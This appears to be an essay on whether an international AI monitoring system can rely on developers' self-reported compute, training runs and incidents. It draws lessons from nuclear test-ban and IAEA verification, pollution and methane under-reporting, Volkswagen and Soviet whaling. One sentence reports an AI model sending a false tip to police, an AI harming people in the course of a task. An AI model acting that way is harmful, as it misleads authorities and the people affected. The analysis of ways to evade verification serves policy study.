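# Dependence on AI companies' self-reporting in an international monitoring system

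## Why an AI monitoring system would depend on company reports

An international monitoring system for artificial intelligence (AI) would let governments pool what they know about who is building the most capable AI models, how much computing power they are using, and what has gone wrong. No such system exists yet, though governments run monitoring systems for other dangerous technologies. The network for detecting nuclear test explosions, for example, gets nearly all of its data from instruments that record physical signals. An AI monitoring system would have few such instruments. Most of its data would have to come from the companies being monitored, and it is not at all clear that states could learn anything reliable that way.

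### The test-ban network

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) bans all nuclear explosions and provides for an International Monitoring System to detect them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna oversees the system. Its page *The International Monitoring System* lists 337 planned facilities in 89 countries, of which 321 are stations and 16 are laboratories. By February 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities had passed certification.

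The stations are of four types. Fifty primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground, which an underground test would produce. Eleven hydroacoustic stations detect sound travelling through the ocean. Sixty infrasound stations record sound waves in the atmosphere that are too low for humans to hear. Eighty radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, and the laboratories help identify what they collect.

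Host states own and operate the stations, usually through a local institution under contract to CTBTO. The University of Alaska Fairbanks runs 22 of them. The newest is an infrasound array at Palmer Station in Antarctica, which CTBTO certified in October 2026, according to the university's *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. Every station must be online at least 98% of the time. Each one digitally signs its data so that staff at the International Data Centre in Vienna can confirm the source, and devices on the equipment housings detect tampering. Under Article IV of the treaty, the centre gives all member states, including those with no stations, equal access to all the raw and processed data it stores.

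The network is a check on governments because an explosion sends waves through rock, water or air that the state responsible cannot stop or alter. The waves cross borders, and stations in other countries record them. North Korea has never signed the treaty, but the network detected all six of the tests it declared between 2006 and 2017.

The network can identify explosions only down to the equivalent of about 500 tonnes of TNT, which a CTBTO statement of 6 February 2026 puts at roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield. On 22 June 2020 it detected two very small seismic events in western China, 12 seconds apart and far below that level. CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said in a further CTBTO statement (2026) that their cause could not be determined from the data alone. On-site inspections might determine it, but the treaty permits them only once it enters into force, and nine of the 44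 states that must ratify it first have not done so.

### The 2019 outage

Host states can also interfere with the network. On 8 August 2019, an explosion near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. Outside analysts concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Four of the network's stations recorded an event coinciding with the blast, according to The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors 'Went Silent' Following Rocket Explosion* (2019).

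Then several radionuclide stations inside Russia stopped transmitting. The two closest to the site stopped two days after the explosion, just before any particles were likely to reach them, according to a simulation posted by the CTBTO's head at the time (The Moscow Times, 2019). By 13 August only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were still sending data, Webb found in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019). Two more were back by 20 August and began sending the CTBTO the data it had missed.

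Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other (Pollack, *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, 2019). His calculation does not rule out a single shared fault, which is closer to what the Russians claimed, though the timing of such a fault would still have been very convenient for Russia. Anne Pellegrino, an expert at the same centre, told the German broadcaster DW that the stations had probably kept recording and that Russia had not passed on the data. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the transmissions "strictly voluntary", which may have been legally correct because the treaty was not in force.

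The blast itself was on record, but the silence mattered for detecting radioactive particles, which might have revealed what kind of engine had exploded. The network depended on Russian stations for those. In modelling on a University of Vienna web page (2019), the plume reached the Russian stations from 10 August and no station outside Russia until about 18 August. So even in this network, some evidence passes first through the state it might embarrass, and with AI, nearly all the evidence passes first through a company.

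### What outsiders can see of AI development

AI development requires compute, which means both the computing power that developers use to build or run AI models and the chips that supply it. Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one elementary calculation. A training run is the computation that uses data to set or change a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A frontier developer is a company or other organization that trains some of the most capable models of its time. Some frontier developers own their data centres, while others rent computing power from companies called cloud providers.

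Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into a model, and for a single run it comes from a simple product:

$$C = N \times r \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $r$ is the number of FLOP each chip actually performs per second, and $t$ is the length of the run in seconds. An outsider may be able to estimate $N$ from the size of a building, and can look up a chip's maximum speed after learning which type of chip is inside. The values of $r$ and $t$ are in the company's own logs. If two companies train models on identical clusters, one for a month and the other for three months, the second model takes three times the compute even though the two buildings look the same throughout.

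Compute is nonetheless the most visible part of AI development. A data centre is a large building that gives off heat, draws a lot of electricity and needs specialised components. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images, along with suppliers' public statements and private documents, among the ways to find a hidden one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips at about 130 megawatts, which is hard to conceal on a public grid. The chip supply chain is also concentrated. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

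Chip sellers have sales records, and cloud providers know who rented how much computing capacity and for how long. But they generally don't know how a developer divides that capacity among training new models, running experiments and serving customers, which the developer decides and records internally. Even a trusted instrument inside the building would not show this division. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers fitting existing chips with tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips, and notes that such devices could not attest to internal information about the computation being performed.

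Smaller targets are also harder to detect from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters, which makes inspections for undeclared sites less useful. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that earlier proposals, which largely rely on controlling hardware, did not work out how little compute a violation must need before enforcement becomes infeasible. AI monitoring has a counterpart to the 500-tonne floor, but nobody has yet established where it is.

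The developer holds almost all the information about a training run, including when it began and ended, how many FLOP it took, what data went in, what the model was for and how it performed in tests. An outsider without help may see that a data centre is busy. If the company later releases the model, outsiders can test it and infer some of this information, but they cannot test a model that the company keeps for internal use.

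The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors needed access to use it, but the measurement did not depend on anything the owner told them. Distinguishing a data centre that is training a frontier model from one that is answering customers' questions is a similar problem, but there is no agreed equivalent of the neutron detector. Full access might still not be enough. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that many properties of frontier models are difficult for their own developers to verify directly, so even an honest company's records would be incomplete on some points.

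Incidents are the third kind of data that a monitoring system would want. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes the limits set for it, though each law defines the term differently. People outside the developer can detect some incidents themselves. A bank that loses money to an AI-driven attack will notice the loss, but it may not know which model was responsible, whether someone instructed the model to attack, or whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. The developer, or whoever was running the model, has the records that could answer those questions. An incident that stays inside the developer's own systems may have no outside witness. A near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not, usually has no outside witness either, because it causes no harm that would alert anyone.

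### From the company to a shared pool

Because so much of the evidence is inside companies, an international system would have to begin by asking them for it. A self-report is information that a company supplies about its own activity, whether voluntarily or because a law requires it. A declaration is a self-report made to an authority under a rule that specifies what it must contain.

The company would first send its declaration to a national authority, the government body that receives company reports under national or EU law. The authority would then add it to an international pool that other states could draw on, much as bank supervisors already pool figures on the largest banks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version of this that researchers have been discussing. Developers would notify their host government, or a designated international body, before training a highly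 capable model, and compute providers would verify the notification before granting access to large-scale compute.

States in the test-ban system also deal with the test-ban organization in Vienna through a national authority, but the seismic data comes from instruments, while the data in an AI monitoring system would come from companies. A digital signature on a seismic recording is valuable because an instrument made the recording and the signature shows that nobody has altered it since. A company could sign its declaration in the same way, but the signature would prove only that the company sent those figures and that they arrived unaltered, not that they were correct.

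Omissions are an even harder problem. CTBTO staff could see that Russian stations had stopped transmitting because they had a list of the stations and expected data from each one. A national authority would notice a missing declaration only if another source had already told it about the training run, and some developers would not have to file a declaration at all. The second step adds another risk, because a government that receives a full declaration may decide to forward only part of it on grounds of trade secrecy or national security.

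An AI monitoring system need not depend on company reports permanently. Chips that could attest to the work they had done, without exposing the model, would give it something closer to a seismometer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates of what it would take to get such chips to the point of production at scale, and they range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The board expects on-chip verification to need a few years in any case, and says an incremental approach would have to start with other techniques, including self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails that are difficult to falsify. It also says that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

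The test-ban network is also a demanding standard, and other parts of nuclear verification have worked with less. The International Atomic Energy Agency tracks the nuclear material that states declare and checks those declarations with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Mauricio Baker's view that, with the right preparations, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than what nuclear arms control has already handled. That is a serious reason not to dismiss a system that begins with declarations. But Baker's view depends heavily on those preparations, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states would be less likely to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least until the security risks became more pressing.

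On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, whose term ends in December, urged states to develop a common framework within a year, with independent oversight and greater transparency about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He formally asked only that member states "begin discussions", according to the UN News Service account that allAfrica carried as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His list of elements for the framework includes basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of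 advanced models, but does not specify who would supply the data.

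## How a company's report can mislead, and what the company gains

Suppose a law requires developers to declare any training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP within two weeks of finishing it, along with the results of their safety tests. A developer has just finished a run of $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Its self-reporting could leave the authority misinformed in five ways.

- **A false report** states something untrue, for instance that the run took $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.
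- **An omitted report** never arrives, although the law required it.
- **A late report** is accurate but comes after the authority could have used it, perhaps when the model has been on sale for six months.
- **A selective report** contains only true statements but gives a wrong impression. The developer might send forty reassuring test results and leave out the alarming one.
- **Silence that the law permits** breaks no rule. If the developer had stopped at $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, it would have owed the authority nothing, though the model might have been nearly as capable as one just over the line.

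Some of these failures are honest mistakes, and they can be hard to tell apart. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that two standard methods of calculating training compute can differ by a factor of two. A company near a threshold could use the lower figure and sincerely believe that it had nothing to declare. A report can also be late because the company was slow to notice the incident, slow to report it, or both. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July 2026, which the company did not notice until late September or disclose to the police until early October. A deadline that runs from discovery would cover only the delay in reporting.

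### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if every fact stated in it is true, and a set of declarations is complete if it leaves out nothing that had to be declared. Rockwood, a former senior lawyer at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the agency checks correctness by confirming that a state has not diverted the nuclear material it declared. It checks completeness by looking for material and activities the state did not declare.

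A false report makes a company's declarations incorrect. A missing report makes them incomplete, as does a late one until it arrives. A selective report can be correct but still incomplete if it leaves out a fact the rules require. A company can leave out anything the rules don't require without making its declarations incorrect or incomplete, so an authority may learn very little from declarations that meet both standards.

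North Korea's first declaration to the IAEA was inaccurate and incomplete. Submitted on 4 May 1992, it listed a small quantity of plutonium, which North Korean officials said they had extracted from damaged reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. Extraction also leaves radioactive waste. The mix of isotopes (forms of an element with different masses) in the plutonium and in the waste depends on the history of the fuel, so samples from one campaign should match. These did not. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared them to "two gloves which don't match" when he briefed the UN Security Council in April 1993 (IAEA 1993). The analysis suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium in several campaigns, and that it had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown.

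The samples exposed a discrepancy in North Korea's initial report but could not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. A kilogram of plutonium is smaller than a fist, but extracting it leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the inspectors asked to take samples at two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency could confirm neither the correctness nor the completeness of the initial report, and its board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993. Even detecting a discrepancy would be harder with AI declarations, because a FLOP count cannot be checked against isotopes in a sample.

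In Iraq, inspectors had been checking only what the state declared. Thorne, who took part in the later inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that inspectors visited the declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but that these took up little more than a quarter of the site. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and related facilities. On 18 April Iraq denied having any such material. Accounts of its second declaration, on 27 April, differ. According to Thorne's chronology, Iraq admitted to some material and facilities unknown to the IAEA, while the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) calls the declaration "selective" and limited to material that Iraq had declared before.

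Iraq admitted much more once inspectors had evidence of their own. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, inspectors noticed an electricity supply that did not fit that use. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up disc-shaped objects that turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. Inspectors later photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying such equipment away from a military camp. On 7 July, a few days after that mission ended, Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It did not acknowledge research on the weapon itself until October.

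Before 1991, the IAEA verified that initial reports were correct but tacitly assumed they were complete, according to Richard Hooper, who managed the reforms that followed (IAEA, 2003). The agency now also tests completeness, using its inspections and other sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) credits this cross-checking with making the system work.

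Even a careful search cannot prove that nothing is missing. Rockwood quotes Blix's admission that no safeguards system can give absolute assurance, but she also points out that such a search is useful. In 2003 the IAEA looked for signs that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, found none, and correctly concluded with high confidence that it had not. Hooper says that assessing completeness takes a great deal of cooperation. South Africa provided it, but North Korea soon stopped cooperating. An AI authority would need similar cooperation from companies, some of which might have something to hide.

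### Declared and undeclared compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adapts an IAEA framework to large-scale compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. Organizations would declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. A verifier would have to confirm that the declared uses are accurate and that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared use could occur in a known data centre, if a company leaves a training run out of its account, or in a cluster that the company has concealed entirely. Erben and colleagues make much the same distinction for the EU's AI Act, between providers that understate a model's training compute and those that never declare the model.

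A declaration can be correct even if the declared activity is unlawful. A company that declares a forbidden training run has still told the authority what it needed to know.

A company that intends to cheat needs only one method to work, and will tend to choose the one least likely to get it caught. The overall chance of detection is therefore roughly that of the weakest check:

$$p = \min(p_{\text{figures}},\ p_{\text{uses}},\ p_{\text{sites}})$$

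Suppose a monitoring system has a 90% chance of catching a false figure, a 60% chance of catching an undeclared use of a known cluster, and a 10% chance of catching an undeclared cluster. A company determined to cheat would choose the method least likely to be caught, so the system would catch it about 10% of the time, and raising the 90% to 99% would make no difference. This simplification ignores the cost of each method, and secretly building a large cluster is much more expensive than reporting a false figure. It also ignores companies that commit a small violation of each kind, hoping that none is big enough to notice.

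### When reporting is the cheaper choice

Economists studied this decision long before anyone proposed self-reporting for AI. In 1968 Gary Becker argued that a state can avoid the expense of catching every offender by catching a fraction and raising the penalty to compensate. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, modelled a firm required to report its own pollution to an authority with limited means of enforcement. Malik (1993) and, independently, Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, then analysed how self-reporting changes law enforcement.

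In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a person who has committed a harmful act can report it and pay a sanction $r$. Otherwise the authority examines that person with probability $p$ and, on finding the act, imposes a larger sanction $s$. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will report if

$$r \le p \times s$$

If the authority sets $r$ equal to $ps$, the same number of people commit the act as would without self-reporting. But enforcement costs less, because the authority no longer has to examine those who come forward.

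For an AI developer, the cost of reporting, $R$, includes much more than a sanction. The loss from being caught, $S$, is the fine plus $R$, assuming that a developer caught concealing something still bears the cost of reporting it. As an invented example, suppose that declaring a routine training run costs $20 million in extra testing and delay, and that the fine for concealing it is $80 million. $S$ is then $100 million.

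| Chance of detection | Average cost of concealing | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 million | $20 million | Conceal |
| 20% | $20 million | $20 million | Either |
| 50% | $50 million | $20 million | Report |

With a fine of $80 million, the developer reports once the chance of detection reaches 20%. If the authority can achieve only a 5% chance, it would have to raise the fine to $380 million to get the same result.

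Suppose that reporting a serious incident would cost the developer $150 million in lawsuits and a postponed release. With the same $80 million fine, $S$ is $230 million, and reporting is cheaper only if the chance of detection is above about 65%. If the chance is 50%, this developer would declare its routine runs but hide the incident. A penalty that works for ordinary declarations can therefore fail for the most important ones, unless it rises with the seriousness of what the company concealed.

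Two of the model's assumptions are also optimistic for AI. The first is that an examination always reveals the truth, which a visit to a data centre may not. The second is that the authority need not examine anyone who has reported. A developer can file a false declaration, so the authority would have to examine those that report too, and would lose much of the saving.

### What reporting costs an AI developer

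The most direct gain from misreporting is avoiding regulation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Erben and colleagues expect that some providers may understate their compute to avoid these duties.

Reporting can also expose trade secrets. The declarations proposed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would cover model weights (the trained parameters), training data and code, a developer's most valuable property. The paper therefore proposes technology that would let a verifier run agreed tests on this material without being able to copy it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that even a brief incident log may be useful to a competitor.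 Their paper, which Kolt worked on at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, proposes sending details of how a model was built only to governments and sharing information about risks and safeguards more widely.

A candid incident report can also serve as evidence against the company that files it. The report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer observes that these details could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Kolt and colleagues add that companies may fear damage to their reputation and being the only one to report while competitors keep quiet. Developers listed on a stock exchange could plausibly also see their share price fall, though the size of the fall is a guess.

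Some companies may respond by finding out less. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter developers from testing rigorously. A developer that never ran a test that would have produced alarming results has no result to conceal, so the deterrence formula does not apply to it. Its silence is legal unless the law also requires the test.

### Reasons to report, and to report too much

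Other incentives favour disclosure. Developers already publish system cards, documents that describe a model's capabilities and risks, and Krawec suggests that they might volunteer more to avoid stricter legislation. Kolt and colleagues suggest sharing safety information only with developers that contribute some themselves. They also suggest that developers pay a deposit, which would be returned in instalments for taking part in good faith.

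Lawmakers can reduce the cost of reporting with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal liability if it reports as required. Kolt and colleagues propose one for AI, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. Suppose that lawsuits accounted for $90 million of the $150 million cost of reporting in the invented incident above, and that a safe harbour removed this amount for companies that report. Reporting would then cost $60 million, while being caught would still cost $230 million. The developer would come forward if the chance of detection were above about 26%, rather than 65%.

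Safe harbours can also weaken deterrence, however. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people decide whether to commit the harmful act by comparing its benefit with the lower of two expected penalties, one for reporting and one for concealing. If $r$ falls well below $ps$, more people report, but more people also commit the act, because the penalty they expect is lower. A generous safe harbour could similarly give an authority very good information about incidents while giving developers less reason to prevent them. A narrower one might stop plaintiffs from using the report itself in court but leave the company liable for any harm they could prove by other means. That would preserve more of the deterrent, though companies would also have more to fear from reporting.

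A company may also gain by overstating its figures. Investors might take a large training run as a sign of strength, so a developer that is raising money has some reason to round up. I know of no documented case of a developer inflating a declaration for this reason, but an authority should not assume that every error will be an understatement.

Even when its reports are accurate, a company can benefit from choosing when to disclose a training run. Erben and colleagues consider a rule that would automatically set the reporting threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest known run were $10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold would be $10^{25}$. A leading developer that disclosed a run of $10^{27}$ would raise the threshold to $10^{26}$ and free its own smaller models from the rules. If it didn't disclose the run, the threshold would stay at $10^{25}$ and smaller competitors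 would remain subject to the rules. Erben and colleagues warn that leading developers might time their disclosures to influence the threshold. They see a similar risk if officials review the threshold at fixed intervals or continuously.

### The argument for relying on company reports

For company reports to give states reliable knowledge of frontier AI development, five things would have to be true:

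1. The law asks for the right facts.
2. Lying or staying silent costs a company more than it gains.
3. Lies and omissions show up in independent data, meaning evidence that the company neither produces nor controls.
4. National authorities pass on the reports they receive.
5. Developers outside the reporting duty are few, or visible by other means.

"Reliable" here means dependable enough to act on, since even the IAEA does not offer certainty. The conditions can also be partly met. For example, if authorities withhold some reports, the governments that received them are still better informed, even though other states are not.

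The conditions depend on one another. Most of the chance of detection in the deterrence formula has to come from independent data, so even an enormous fine will have little effect if lies and omissions leave no trace outside the company. Whistleblowers are a partial exception, because they can expose a lie from inside. Deterrence also cannot make up for a badly drafted law, because a company that answers the wrong questions truthfully has done nothing punishable. Nor can a developer with no duty to report be punished for silence, so even a small disadvantage to reporting is enough to keep it quiet.

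## What self-reported data has been worth in other fields

Governments already rely heavily on self-reports. Factories report their own pollution, taxpayers their own income and whaling nations their own catches, and usually nobody checks the individual figures. In a few of these fields, researchers have compared the reports with evidence that the reporters did not control, and found that they range from almost perfectly accurate to largely invented.

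These comparisons are biased toward fields that have a second source to check self-reports against, because nobody can measure the error in a self-report without one. Some AI reporting would have no second source.

### Pollution reports and outside measurements

US factories report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes them in the Toxics Release Inventory. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that factories reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors recorded. Factories reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops in concentrations.

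They also looked for signs of invention in the figures themselves. In many large collections of numbers, low first digits are more common than high ones, a pattern known as Benford's law:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Here $P(d)$ is the share of numbers whose first digit is $d$. About 30% should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9, but people who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. The plants' figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit the expected pattern, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that the plants were not reporting accurate estimates.

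The digit test cannot identify which plants were wrong, or in which direction. It also cannot distinguish lying from laziness, since an engineer who rounds everything to the nearest 50 would fail too. The inaccuracy may have been temporary. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that lead reports later became more accurate, which they call a puzzle. The test would be of little use for AI because it needs hundreds of figures, and frontier developers would file far fewer declarations.

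Self-reported data from China's coal power plants is easier to assess because the rules changed on a known date. From 1 July 2014, plants in most regions had to keep sulphur dioxide in their chimney gases below 200 milligrams per cubic metre, down from 400. In "key" regions, which were more polluted and more populous, the new limit was 50. Monitors in the chimneys took hourly readings, which the plants uploaded to public websites.

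In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) collected these readings from 256 plants in four provinces. They compared the readings from 35 relatively isolated plants with NASA satellite readings averaged over a circle of 35 kilometres around each plant. Most plants had too many neighbours for this comparison to work.

Outside the key regions, the isolated plants reported a fall of about 33%, while the satellite recorded a 21% fall. Among the most isolated plants, both figures were about 27%. In the key regions, where the limit was strictest, plants reported a fall of 51%, but the satellite recorded essentially no change. The paper measures changes on a logarithmic scale, which somewhat overstates large falls.

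The key-region result comes from only 190 monthly observations, and the satellite estimate has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. But if these plants had been reporting as accurately as those elsewhere, the satellite should have shown a fall of about 33%, well outside that margin. Karplus and colleagues consider manipulation plausible but not proven. Plants could also have shifted production to dirtier units that had no monitor. Either way, an authority that looked only at the uploaded readings would have believed in a large improvement that probably did not happen.

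Two other details of the study fit the manipulation explanation. In the key regions, plants' reported compliance improved substantially after gaps of a few weeks in their data, but not after gaps elsewhere. China's penalties for falsifying data had also been lower than those for exceeding the limit, so a plant that could not meet the new standard had a financial reason to lie. Many plants in the key regions still reported honestly that they were failing, and just after the deadline about half of their hourly readings were over the limit.

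The Chinese monitors were automatic instruments, similar to the power meters and chip monitors that some researchers propose for data centres. An instrument on a company's premises is only as trustworthy as the arrangements that stop the company from interfering with it or running work that it doesn't measure.

In the United States, carmakers run their own laboratory emissions tests and submit the results to the EPA, which repeats only some of them. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised laboratory tests and turned the emissions controls fully on, then turned them down on the road. A repeat test in the EPA's laboratory would therefore have confirmed the company's false result.

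Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which commissioned the tests, had expected to show that diesel cars sold in the United States were clean. Regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation for more than a year before it admitted in September 2015 that it had cheated on emissions tests. By then it had sold about 11 million of the cars worldwide. Courts later sent some of its managers to prison.

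### Methane and the trouble with honest estimates

Oil and gas companies release methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, both through leaks and deliberately. For years EPA has estimated the national total mainly by multiplying counts of equipment by emission factors, which are average leak rates for each type. Companies use similar prescribed methods in their reports to EPA, though the national inventory is not simply the sum of those reports.

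*Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the supply chain emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60% more than the 8.1 million in EPA's inventory. It reaches this national total by scaling up measurements taken downwind of whole facilities, usually with little or no warning to the operator, and checks the method against aircraft measurements over nine producing areas.

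The methane inventory was probably too low mainly because it missed malfunctions. A small share of sites produces a large share of the methane, often because a tank hatch is open or a valve has stuck. Emission factors derived from properly working equipment miss those releases. Measurement teams also need an operator's permission to go on site, and operators with cleaner sites may be more willing to grant it. A company could therefore have followed the official method exactly and still reported far too little methane.

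Staff of the US House of Representatives' science committee found that oil and gas companies held internal data pointing to much higher emissions than official figures did. Their report, *Seeing CH4 Clearly*, describes a single leak that may have equalled more than 80% of the methane one company reported for all its 2020 production in the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico. The company had followed the EPA's prescribed methodology. Under the definitions nuclear inspectors use, such a declaration might even count as complete, because the rules did not require the company to report what it had learned.

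More recent measurements show a larger gap. MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026) flew an instrument over 12 basins that account for 70% of US onshore production. In *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, they estimated that oil and gas operations there released 7.9 million tonnes of methane a year, about five times EPA's figure of 1.6 million for the same areas.

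However, that ratio overstates the national error. EPA's inventory assigns another 6.1 million tonnes to the rest of the onshore industry, which accounts for only 30% of production, so the inventory seems to put much of the methane in the wrong places. EPA's national onshore total of 7.7 million tonnes is still slightly less than MacKay and colleagues estimated for the 12 basins alone. Their flights took place in daytime in 2023, sometimes only once per basin, while EPA's figures are for 2020. But *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins* (Williams, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026), which used satellite data from 2024 and 2025, also found that official inventories were consistently too low across the counties and districts it examined.

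Texas provides a more direct test of company reports. Oil and gas operators there must tell the state how much gas they flare (burn off) and vent (release unburned). In the 12 months ending in November 2024, they reported flaring 118 billion cubic feet and venting 2 billion. *Drilling Down on Methane Loss* (2026), by the US clean-energy research organization RMI, estimates that the true total was between about 375 and 551 billion.

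RMI noticed that operators reported producing oil but no gas from more than a third of Texas's oil wells, which is physically impossible. It estimated the missing gas from similar wells with more plausible reports, and assumed that operators had vented or flared any gas they had not sold. The result is therefore an inference by an organization that campaigns for cleaner energy. Operators may also have left out some of the gas legally, because Texas allows some small releases without a report. Even so, anyone checking the reports should have noticed oil wells that produced no gas.

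According to RMI, most of the missing gas was vented. A satellite instrument can detect flares at night but not unburned gas, which makes flaring harder to under-report than venting. If RMI is right, the operators reported flaring, which others could observe, much more accurately than venting.

Sources of methane data can also disappear, because satellites stop working and governments can stop requiring company reports. MethaneSAT, the satellite that Williams and colleagues used, stopped operating in June 2025 after about 15 months. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for most industries and suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for companies' 2025 reports from March to October 2026 while the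 agency considered that proposal.

### When states report to an international body

The International Whaling Commission set catch limits and protected some species, but relied on each whaling nation to report its own catches. For decades the only inspectors on Soviet ships were Soviet. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) estimates that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales after the Second World War and that the government left nearly 180,000 of them out of its reports. In the Southern Hemisphere, it reported fewer than 3,000 humpback whales when its ships had killed more than 48,000.

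Soviet planners set whaling targets and crews earned bonuses for exceeding them, so the government gained from the catches it was concealing. Scientists at the International Whaling Commission used the false figures to estimate how many whales remained. Other countries were suspicious but could not count carcasses on a factory ship in the Antarctic. Illegal catches fell sharply after 1972, when ships began to carry foreign observers. The Russian biologist Alexei Yablokov disclosed the full story only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Some of his colleagues had secretly kept the real catch records.

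Penalties on whaling companies would not have stopped the fraud, because the government responsible for imposing them was running it. An international AI pool would have the same problem with any state that had its own reasons to hide a training run.

The evidence on self-reporting is much better for the chemical CFC-11. Manufacturers used it to make insulating foam until the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, phased it out. Governments report their production to the treaty's secretariat, and the total they reported was close to zero from 2006 on. Independent scientific networks also measure the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere. Because scientists know how slowly the gas breaks down, they can use these measurements to calculate how much is being emitted.

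*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling about half as fast after 2012 as before. Emissions must have risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but they could not easily explain a sustained increase, so the most likely cause was new, unreported production.

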